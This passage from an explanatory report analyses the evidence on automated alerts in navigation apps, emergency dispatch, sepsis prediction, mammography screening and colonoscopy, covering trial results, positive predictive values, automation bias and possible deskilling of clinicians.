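The road owner has the strongest duty, since a barrier protects everyone, including people without an app. The owner was easy to identify in Uttar Pradesh but not in Hickory, where a highway patrol sergeant could only refer WSOC-TV viewers to the developer, whose company no longer existed.

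An app maker's responsibility is greatest once it has received a specific warning. Saima Khan, an Indian lawyer, told the BBC that India's Information Technology Act protects Google Maps as an intermediary, a platform that only passes on information from others. But Khan said Google might still be liable for negligence if someone could prove that it had received correct information in time and failed to act on it. The Hickory allegations fit that description better than the known facts in Uttar Pradesh do.

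In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act similarly protects online services from many claims over content that other people supply, but it does not necessarily protect a company's own design choices. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) describes *Lemmon v. Snap*, a 2021 case in which a federal appeals court allowed claims that Snapchat's "Speed Filter" was defectively designed and encouraged dangerous behaviour. The Paxson family's complaint is also partly about design, as they accuse Google of making a defective app and of having no proper system for acting on reports. However, the *Lemmon* ruling was not about navigation and does not bind a North Carolina court.

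Paxson's own driving could also matter, because North Carolina keeps the old rule of contributory negligence. Under this rule, a person whose carelessness contributed to an accident usually recovers nothing, even if the other side was mostly to blame. The family also alleges gross negligence, and the rule generally does not defeat that claim. On the facts they allege, the case against Paxson is weak, because he had only a few seconds in the dark to react, while Google had two years to act on the reports.

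### Faster closure data

Google has since tried to get closure information sooner, especially in India. In November 2025, Ramani announced in *Google Maps in India* (2025) that the National Highways Authority would start sharing information on closures and repairs in near real time. Traffic police in 18 cities were already reporting closures to Google, and users were reporting about 150,000 disruptions a day. The app also began warning drivers, on screen and by voice, as they approached accident-prone stretches in four cities. Ramani, who runs Google Maps in India, still asked drivers to "remain alert and exercise caution".

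These changes address the slow flow of information that caused trouble in Los Angeles. They would help less with a bridge like the one over the Ramganga, which belonged to a state department and stood outside the big cities, unless the department reported it. They would not help at all with a private bridge that had no owner willing to report it.

Cooperation between Los Angeles and mapping app companies has been slow to arrange. In November 2018, almost a year after the Skirball fire, a committee recommended that the city's transport department lead data-sharing negotiations with the companies, according to the Los Angeles City Council's *Mobile Mapping Applications (Apps) / Impact to Neighborhood City Streets* (2018). The committee's main concern was traffic on residential streets. ABC7's *Los Angeles City Hall wants mobile apps to help ease traffic* reports that apps again sent drivers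 the wrong way during the later Getty and Palisades fires.

Apps could also tell drivers more about the route itself. The Swiss researchers who collected 90 reports of traffic incidents suggest this in SNSF's *Preventing GPS-caused traffic chaos*, mainly so that drivers can choose to avoid residential areas. For safety, an app could show that no one has driven a road for a month, or that a user has reported a bridge missing and nobody has checked. A driver who saw that before setting off could take another road.

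## Alarms for cardiac arrest and sepsis

Emergency dispatchers and hospital staff can usually check an alert, whereas drivers who get bad directions often have nothing to check them against. A dispatcher can ask the caller another question, and a doctor can order a blood test. Researchers have tested alerts for dispatchers and doctors in randomised trials, in which chance decides who sees the alert. Such trials can show whether an alert improves the outcome, which the evidence on drowning alarms has not settled.

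### Detecting cardiac arrest over the phone

In cardiac arrest the heart stops pumping blood, and the patient's chance of survival falls with every minute without CPR. The person who calls emergency services is often the only one who can start CPR in time. A dispatcher can explain how to do it but must first recognise the arrest, and dispatchers miss about a quarter of arrests. Arrests can be hard to recognise because some callers are not beside the patient, and because many patients gasp for a while after they collapse, which a caller can mistake for breathing.

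Software from Corti, a Danish company, analysed calls to Copenhagen's emergency centre. One neural network turned the sound into text, and a second model used the text to estimate the probability of a cardiac arrest. In live use, the software updated this estimate every second using everything said so far. When the estimate passed a set threshold, an alert appeared on the dispatcher's main screen. The software gave no explanation for its predictions, according to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*.

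In *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest*, Blomberg, Folke and colleagues (2019) compared the software with dispatchers on 108,607 recorded calls from 2014, 918 of which were about a cardiac arrest. They trained the software on some of the recordings and tested it on others.

| | Software | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 84.1% | 72.5% |
| Specificity | 97.3% | 98.8% |
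| Positive predictive value | 20.9% | 33.0% |
| Median time to recognition | 44 seconds | 54 seconds |

The software found 117 arrests that the dispatchers missed, and missed 10 that they found. Its specificity was only 1.5 percentage points lower than theirs, but it raised about 2,900 false alarms in a year, compared with about 1,300 for the dispatchers. The dispatchers' figure is less certain because the researchers had to find those false alarms by searching the call logs for words such as "lifeless".

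### The Copenhagen trial

In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) studied how the alerts affected dispatchers during real calls. The centre received 226,130 calls between September 2018 and December 2019. The software analysed 169,049 of them and missed the rest because its servers could not handle the load.

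The software flagged 5,847 calls as likely arrests, and the researchers randomised 5,242 of them. Dispatchers saw the alert in 2,581 calls, while in the other 2,661 the software recorded the alert but didn't show it. The researchers then excluded false alarms and other cases, such as repeat calls and arrests in which someone had already started CPR. That left 654 confirmed arrests, 318 with a visible alert and 336 with a hidden one.

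Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of the arrests when they saw the alert and 90.5% when they did not. They gave CPR instructions in 64.8% of calls with a visible alert and 61.9% of those without. Neither difference was statistically significant. Dispatchers took about 1 minute 42 seconds on average to recognise an arrest in both groups.

### Why the alerts changed so little

During the trial, the software still had a higher sensitivity than the dispatchers across all the calls it analysed (85.0%, compared with 77.5%). But an alert can only increase the number of arrests recognised if the dispatcher would otherwise miss one. Dispatchers recognised most of the arrests that the software flagged even without seeing an alert, missing only 32 of 336.

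This also left the trial with too little statistical power. The researchers had designed it to detect a gain of 10 percentage points, based on the earlier comparison. Since dispatchers already recognised 90.5% of the flagged arrests unaided, even perfect alerts could have added only 9.5 points. The counts are compatible with anything from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 7. Reliably detecting a gain of 2.6 points would take roughly 1,700 confirmed arrests in each group, five times as many as the trial had. That gain would be worth having, since it would mean about 20 more recognised arrests a year in the Copenhagen region.

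The timing is harder to attribute to chance. On average, visible alerts appeared 20 seconds before the dispatcher recognised the arrest, and hidden alerts came 22 seconds before. Dispatchers therefore seem to have continued their questions at almost the same pace whether or not a warning was on the screen. In some calls, the dispatcher may also have recognised the arrest before the alert came.

The dispatchers had good reason to be cautious. Under the protocol, any dispatcher who accepted an alert was to send an ambulance and a doctor's vehicle immediately, but only 17.8% of the software's alerts were correct, compared with 55.8% of the dispatchers' own suspicions. Most alerts were false because only about 1 call in 150 was about a cardiac arrest. Alarm fatigue from the number of alerts is less likely to explain the dispatchers' caution, since the whole centre saw only about five a day.

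If dispatchers had acted on every alert, including the hidden ones, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7%. That is about 28 extra ambulances for each additional arrest recognised, which may be acceptable in a city with ambulances to spare but not where another patient would have to wait.

Blomberg and colleagues concluded that they should have given dispatchers more training on the alerts. It might help more if the alert prompted dispatchers to check again whether the patient was awake and breathing normally. In the 2014 calls, dispatchers were less likely to have asked about consciousness when they missed an arrest that the software found. Checking again after a false alert would take a few seconds and would not tie up an ambulance. The trial did not test this kind of alert.

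The same dispatchers took calls in both groups, so they may have learned from the alerts and done better on calls where none was shown, which would also shrink the difference. A larger trial would help, but little research has followed. *Artificial intelligence in cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, a review from July 2026, included 59 studies, but only three were about recognising an arrest or activating the emergency response, and two of those were the Copenhagen studies.

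### How a hospital calculates a sepsis score

A cardiac arrest has a fairly clear beginning, but sepsis often develops over hours, and its early signs, such as fever and fast breathing, have many other causes. Karandeep Singh, a researcher at the University of Michigan, said that doctors can be certain of sepsis afterwards but are often unsure while it is happening. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research in which each hour of delay in treating sepsis was associated with a 4% increase in mortality.

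Many American hospitals use a sepsis model from Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records. The first version, from 2018, is a logistic regression. It multiplies each piece of information about a patient, such as temperature or breathing rate, by a fixed weight and adds up the results. It then converts the sum, z, into a risk between 0 and 1:

risk = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z)

For example, if faster breathing and a higher temperature raise z from −3 to −2, the risk rises from about 5% to 12%. Epic presents the result as a score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 minutes.

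### The Michigan test of Epic's model

In 2021 Andrew Wong, Singh and colleagues published a test of this model at the University of Michigan's hospital. They used 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019 and counted a score of 6 or higher as an alert. The results were:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
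| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 18% of all patients but only 33% of those with sepsis. Its specificity was 83%, and the base rate of sepsis was 6.6%. The formula for positive predictive value then gives

(0.33 × 0.066) ÷ [(0.33 × 0.066) + (0.17 × 0.934)] = 0.12

Of the flagged patients, 12% had sepsis. Singh explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that staff would have to evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one case, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert.

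Many of those 843 patients did not need the alert, because doctors were already treating them. Only 183 had sepsis, got an alert and had not received timely antibiotics. That is 1 in 38 of the patients flagged, which is probably the best measure of what the alerts could have added.

Epic had reported much better results, with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, compared with 0.63 in the Michigan test. The AUROC, the usual summary measure, is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Singh said Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used clinical criteria as well as billing codes, and excluded scores the model gave after a clinician had intervened.

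A later Michigan study examined how much the model depended on doctors' own suspicions. When the researchers used only data from before a patient with sepsis had received tests or treatment, the model did no better than chance, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). A doctor who orders a blood culture already suspects sepsis, so a model that uses such clues can look accurate without adding to what the doctor knows.

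Results also differed widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs for the first version from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. These hospitals most need an early warning. Singh called for more regulatory oversight of such software, and that oversight depends partly on whether medical-device rules cover the software.

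### Version 2

Epic released a new model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones, and hospitals can adjust it using records of their own past patients. Its inputs include age, diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs, nurses' assessments and medication.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the model on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. To compare the health systems fairly, they set the threshold at each one so that the model detected 60% of sepsis cases.

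| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate of sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Version 2 performed better than version 1 at all four sites. It was most accurate at MetroHealth, in Cleveland, but a larger share of its alerts were correct in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common.

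At Michigan, sensitivity rose from 33% in the 2021 test to 60% in the 2026 test, while specificity was 83% in both. But the share of alerts that were correct rose only from 12% to 13%, because sepsis was rarer among the patients in the newer test. At the 2021 base rate, it would have been about 20%. The two tests defined sepsis differently, so this comparison is approximate.

The alert threshold that detected 60% of sepsis cases was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria within their first hour in hospital, before a blood count was available. The model's scores are unreliable at that stage. If staff responded every time the score was above the threshold, they would check 21 to 35 alerts for each case that developed within 12 hours. Silencing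 repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the number of alerts but does not make the remaining ones more accurate.

By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, and more than 100 organisations still used the original. Wong and colleagues did not study whether the new version saves lives.

### TREWS: prompt and late responses

Staff can also ignore an accurate alert. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary from October 2026, reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from Epic's model in 2023. It contrasts this with the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which Johns Hopkins researchers developed with nurses and intensive-care doctors. TREWS requires a clinician to evaluate the patient and confirm or dismiss the suspicion of sepsis, so the system records whether anyone has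 responded.

Adams and colleagues reported results for TREWS in 2022. The system monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals, and the analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom it had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower (18.7% in relative terms) among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the others, according to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*. These figures imply death rates of about 14% in the first group and 18% in the second.

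All 6,877 patients had an alert, so this comparison is between prompt and late responses, not between hospitals with and without TREWS. Nobody assigned patients to a prompt response. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* points out that a late confirmation may mean the care team was small or overwhelmed, which would harm patients with or without an alert. Staff may also have been slower to confirm alerts for dying patients who had chosen comfort care, or for patients with several illnesses whose symptoms were hard to interpret. Each of these would make prompt confirmation look more effective than it was.

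The bias could also be in the opposite direction, since doctors probably respond fastest to the sickest patients. Adams and colleagues adjusted for many differences, but only for those in the records. The commentary calls the study a trial that showed reduced mortality, which is too strong for a comparison without randomisation. It also attributes much of TREWS's success to involving nurses and doctors in the design. That is plausible, but TREWS and Epic's model differ in several other ways, as the commentary acknowledges.

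### The SCREEN trial

The largest randomised trial of sepsis alerts, SCREEN, used simple rules rather than machine learning. It ran in five Saudi hospitals between October 2019 and July 2021. A patient's nurse and doctor received an alert when at least two of three signs appeared within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. Staff were trained to respond, and the alert guided them through an assessment.

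*Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* describes the trial's stepped-wedge design. The researchers randomly divided 45 wards into nine groups. At first the software recorded alerts on every ward without showing them. The groups then switched to visible alerts one after another until all the wards had them. This design lets a hospital introduce a system everywhere and still have a comparison, but patients with visible alerts come mostly from later months, which in SCREEN included much of the COVID-19 pandemic.

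On wards with visible alerts, 937 of 29,442 patients (3.2%) died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 961 of 30,613 (3.1%) on the other wards. After the researchers adjusted for time, ward and differences between patients, the risk of death was 15% lower with visible alerts (margin of error: 7% to 23% lower).

The whole benefit therefore comes from the adjustment. Some adjustment was clearly necessary, since Critical Care Reviews reports that 11.8% of patients in the visible-alert group had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% in the other group, and that more of them had weakened immune systems. Other results are harder to reconcile with a large benefit. Fewer patients in the visible-alert group triggered an alert at all (14.6% compared with 17.6%), though that group was supposedly sicker. Even after adjustment, emergency calls for patients who had collapsed were more common with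 visible alerts, as were new kidney dialysis and *C. difficile*, a gut infection that often follows antibiotics. However, fewer patients needed drugs to support their blood pressure.

The alerts changed treatment. Among patients who triggered one, 14.4% received intravenous fluids within 12 hours when staff could see the alert, compared with 6.8% when they could not. Nurses acknowledged 73% of the visible alerts.

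In Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really*, a physician called the benefit minuscule and argued that hospitals should not change their practice because of it. The article calculates one life saved per 1,000 patients from the unadjusted death rates, but those rates are slightly higher with alerts. The adjusted result corresponds to one death prevented for every 206 patients screened. In a hospital with 20,000 ward admissions a year, that would be almost 100 deaths prevented, which is far from minuscule. However, the unadjusted figures are a good reason to doubt that the effect is real. The physician also objects that the trial counted only deaths in hospital, so a patient who went home and died a week later counted as a survivor.

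### Other trials of sepsis alerts

Seven earlier randomised trials, with 3,409 sepsis patients in total, also leave the effect of alerts on deaths uncertain. Across the trials, the odds of death were 16% lower with alerts, but the margin of error runs from 40% lower to 18% higher. On average, patients got antibiotics only about five minutes sooner.

Some individual trials found larger effects on treatment. One, reported in ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*, tested Epic's sepsis model in an emergency department, with an alert that also notified a pharmacist. Among 598 patients with sepsis, the median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 hours to 2.3, and patients spent 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*. The trial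 covered a single hospital, but its result suggests that even a model with poor accuracy elsewhere can help if its alert reaches someone whose job is to act on it.

The same review describes a trial of a machine-learning alert at a Thai hospital. The alert raised the share of sepsis patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%. The median time to antibiotics fell only from 50 minutes to 46, probably because the hospital was already treating patients quickly.

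Better treatment does not always lead to fewer deaths. *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care*, by Leisman, Deng and colleagues, tested a system that paged clinicians when a patient with suspected sepsis was at risk of not getting the recommended care within three hours. The hospital switched the pages on and off every seven days. With the pages on, 22.7% of patients received all the recommended care, compared with 17.1% with them off, but death rates were almost identical, at 8.4% and 8.3%. The main analysis included only 1,377 patients, so it could have missed a modest reduction in deaths.

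In 2026 researchers tested a large language model from Clariyon that sent recommendations on sepsis care to 66 physicians at two emergency departments of the University of California, San Diego. Clinical Trials Arena reports that the aim was to improve compliance with care standards. Hospitals have reason to want this because regulators judge them on compliance, but Leisman's results show that compliance is not the same as survival.

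### From detection to survival

The Michigan figures suggest that a model can flag hundreds of patients with sepsis and still prevent few deaths. Of 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged 843, and only 183 of those were still waiting for timely antibiotics. If a prompt response to an alert lowers the risk of death by 3.3 percentage points, the full difference in the TREWS study, responding promptly for all 183 would have prevented about six deaths in more than ten months. Staff would have had to check 6,971 flagged patients to achieve this. Responding to only 13% of the alerts would have prevented fewer than one death.

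This estimate combines figures from different hospitals, and version 2 should do better, but it still shows why higher sensitivity alone achieves little. In Copenhagen, too, the software detected hundreds of arrests, but the potential gain was only 54. Dispatchers gave CPR instructions in about 7 in 10 of the arrests they recognised, so even if they had followed every alert, they would have given instructions for only about 37 more patients.

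A more useful test of an alarm would therefore count the patients it finds before staff do and who are then treated sooner. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, includes 11 studies of machine-learning alerts, only three of which measured outcomes in real use.

One way to reduce the losses is to have the alert call for help directly, without waiting for a nurse or doctor to decide. In a study by Nahass and colleagues, an AI alert automatically called a hospital's rapid response team when a patient was getting worse. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, reports fewer deaths and more team calls after the change. This was an association, so other improvements at the hospital may explain part of the drop in deaths. The team still decides how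 to treat the patient, but nobody filters out false alarms before it sets off, and each false alarm takes the team away from other patients.

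## AI that reads cancer-screening images

Sepsis alerts give hospital staff extra work because somebody has to check each one. In breast screening, AI can also reduce the workload. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), although fewer than 1 in 100 women screened have cancer. A meta-analysis cited in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, found that the second reading detects about 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women. Many countries don't have enough breast radiologists to keep reading every mammogram twice.

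### How the MASAI software sorted mammograms

The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could make most second readings unnecessary. Transpara, a deep-learning program from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each mammogram scored 1 to 9, and two read each one scored 10.

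For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists read the images first without the marks and then with them. The software flagged the 1% of mammograms it rated as highest risk, and radiologists had instructions to recall the women for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

Radiologists could see the risk score from the start. Lång and colleagues intended it to influence them, hoping to make good use of a mild form of automation bias. A radiologist who knows that cancer is rare at low scores may recall fewer healthy women, and may look harder at images with high scores, where cancer is more common.

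The software's marks and scores advised radiologists, but it also acted by sorting the mammograms. Under the four-stage model of Parasuraman and colleagues, this automation extends to implementation, because the software removed the second reader from about 93% of mammograms without anyone approving each case. A radiologist still read every mammogram, and only radiologists could decide whether to recall a woman. But a woman with cancer whose mammogram scored 4 lost the second reader she would have had in ordinary screening.

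### What the trial found

Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI or to standard double reading. Only 172 women had opted out. The women did not know which group they were in, but the radiologists did. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the screening results. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round.

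| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer (false positives) | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers (margin of error 9% to 51%) with 44% fewer readings. At 50 readings an hour, the rate Lång and colleagues assume, the reduction saved almost 1,000 hours of radiologists' time.

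The result for interval cancers is less certain. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports "fewer missed cancer cases", and the trial did find 12% fewer interval cancers. But the margin of error runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference could easily be chance. The researchers set out to show that AI would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%, and they narrowly succeeded. The trial therefore gives good evidence that a programme can drop nearly half its readings without a large rise in interval cancers, but only weak evidence that interval cancers fall.

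The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer found afterwards. Because the women were assigned to groups at random, about the same number in each group should have had cancer. That leaves 65 extra cancers in the AI group. Many of these would probably have been found at the next screening round instead. Some might never have made the woman ill, in which case finding them led to needless treatment. The sensitivity figures don't distinguish between these cases, because every cancer found at screening raises sensitivity, even a harmless one.

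The types of cancer found are fairly reassuring on this point. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, meaning they had begun to grow into surrounding tissue. The other 23 were in situ, meaning they were still confined to where they started. The AI group had no more of the lowest-grade in situ cancers in the milk ducts than the other group. Most of the increase was in tumours of up to 2 centimetres. Later screening rounds should show whether finding these cancers early leads to fewer advanced ones.

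Radiologists also rejected much of the software's advice. In an earlier analysis of the first 80,000 women, the software flagged 490 mammograms as extra high risk. Radiologists recalled 189 of those women, and 136 had cancer. Recalling the other 301 could have increased false positives in the AI group by about half.

MASAI tested the sorting, scores and marks together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. The trial was also limited to one country, one AI system, one type of mammography machine and mostly experienced readers, according to a breast radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026). Lund University says many Swedish regions have started using AI in screening anyway.

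### The German study, PRAIM

PRAIM was more than four times as large as MASAI, but its design was weaker. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) compared 260,739 women screened with AI and 201,079 screened without it at 12 German sites. Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms. The software, from the company Vara, tagged the least suspicious mammograms as "normal". It also had a "safety net", which alerted a radiologist only if they had judged a mammogram clear that the software rated highly suspicious.

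Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (margin of error 6% to 31%). They also recalled slightly fewer women with AI. Some of the evidence for the safety net is quite direct. Its alert led radiologists to change a "clear" reading for 204 women who were then diagnosed with cancer. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, which is probably too strong, since the second radiologist might have caught some of them.

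The study's main weakness is that radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the AI, and they could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some read the tagged mammograms in the AI software and then switched to their usual program for the harder ones. They had practical reasons for switching, such as the AI software having no zoom function at first. As a result, the AI group contained more easy cases, and the researchers had to change their analysis plan to correct for what they call "severe selection bias".

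Before the statistical adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, a difference of about 8%. More than half of the reported gain therefore comes from the adjustment. The direction of the adjustment makes sense, and the result held up under several other methods, but no method can fully correct for radiologists' unrecorded reasons. MASAI avoided this problem because a computer assigned each woman to a group.

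PRAIM also had no data on interval cancers when it was published. The extra cancers it found came to one per 1,000 women, and about 0.6 per 1,000 were in situ cancers in the milk ducts. Overdiagnosis is therefore a greater concern than in MASAI. Vara employees co-wrote the study.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms tagged "normal". Radiologists would have had 57% less to read, and the programme would still have found 16.7% more cancers than without AI. It would have missed the 20 cancers that radiologists found in the AI group despite a "normal" tag.

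### When the AI is wrong

Finding those 20 cancers depended on radiologists looking properly at images that software had called normal. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), tested how well radiologists resist wrong advice. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks, and gave them suggestions that they said came from an AI system. The suggestions for the first 10 mammograms were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong.

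| Radiologists' experience | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists' experience made almost no difference to their accuracy when the AI's suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but they still misread more than half of the mammograms. A clinic that judged its radiologists only on cases where the AI was right could not tell which of them were able to correct its mistakes.

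The experiment probably exaggerates the danger in daily work. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which encouraged trust, but 30% of the later ones were wrong, far more than a clinic would accept. A wrong grade also doesn't always change what happens to the patient. Because all the radiologists saw a suggestion for every image, the results don't show how they would have graded the same images unaided.

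In a later experiment, radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested that a mammogram was clear, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The radiologists also spent less time looking at the cancers.

Both screening studies partly protected against this. Radiologists in MASAI read each image before turning on the marks, and those in PRAIM gave an opinion before the safety net appeared. But they saw the low score or the "normal" tag first, so this protected them more against false marks than false reassurance. Any harm from false reassurance in MASAI was too small to cause a clear rise in interval cancers. Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America that it could help to show users how probable each AI output is, teach them how the system reasons and make them feel accountable for their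 decisions.

### Polish endoscopists before and after AI

Doctors who regularly use AI might also lose skill, which would show only when they work without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied this at four Polish centres. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancer. The standard measure of skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

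In late 2021, the centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen. They then used it on some days and not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The 19 endoscopists had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
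|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, with AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

After AI was introduced, unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. Detection was higher with AI than without it, but no higher than it had been before AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues point out that this could affect how people interpret the randomised trials, which found an average gain of 8.1 points from AI. If using AI makes doctors worse when they work without it, some of that gain comes from a weaker comparison group.

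The study was observational, and the drop may have other causes. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), said the extra workload might explain it, since the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. A rushed doctor withdraws the camera faster and sees less, but the researchers had no data on withdrawal times, so they couldn't check whether this happened. The patients may also have differed from earlier ones, because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022 and the centres then took more people from their waiting lists.

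Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much over a short period. They use this to dismiss other explanations that involve time, but it also counts against deskilling. A change in attention seems more plausible. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI was on, and a habit of waiting for the AI's marks could carry over to days when the AI is off.

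The drop was mainly in less serious growths. The average number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, was the same in both periods, and the doctors found six cancers before and eight after. These are small numbers, but there is no sign in them that the doctors were missing more of the most dangerous growths.

In a letter about the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer to call the change "skill reallocation". They argue that when a tool reliably does part of a task, doctors practise that part less and turn their attention to other parts, which is harmful only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the tool fails. Three of the study's researchers replied that their work was "hypothesis-generating" and called for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

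### Newer evidence from Japan

A longer study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), found no decline in detection without AI over three years. It followed a Japanese centre that installed AI in half of its examination rooms, and analysed 4,712 patients from 2021 to 2023, half of them examined with AI. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas kept their high detection rate. If AI gradually wore down unaided skill, the decline should have been clearer after three years than after three months. But the study covered only one centre and was also observational.

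In February 2026, the letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* raised a different concern about the same data. Doctors found more large adenomas without AI, and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. The letter suggests that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. Such a big difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could be due to differences between the patients. An invasive cancer is usually harder to overlook than a small adenoma, so the rooms without AI may simply have had more patients with cancer.

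The MASAI breast-screening trial offers an indirect check on whether working with AI weakens radiologists' unaided reading. The same radiologists read for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group to read. If their unaided reading had weakened, cancer detection in the group without AI should have fallen. It was 5.0 per 1,000, about the same as in the programme before the trial. However, these radiologists still read without AI about half the time, and they would not get that practice in a programme that always uses AI.

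### More cancers found, weaker checking

A screening programme can find more cancer with AI even if its doctors get worse at finding cancer themselves. Suppose that a radiologist alone finds 70% of cancers, the AI alone finds 80%, and their misses are unrelated. If the radiologist acts on everything that either of them finds, the share they find together is

1 − (1 − 0.70) × (1 − 0.80) = 94%

Now suppose that after some years with AI the radiologist's unaided rate has dropped to 50%. For every 1,000 cancers, the results would be:

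| Radiologist's unaided rate | Found with AI | Found by the radiologist among the 200 the AI misses | Found if the AI is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 940 | 140 | 700 |
| 50% | 900 | 100 | 500 |

The programme still finds 200 more cancers than it did before it had AI, so its managers would consider it a success. Only 4 of the 20 points the radiologist has lost show up in the combined result, because the AI makes up for the other 16. A better AI would hide even more of the loss. The loss matters most when the AI fails, for example after a faulty update or with a new type of scanner.

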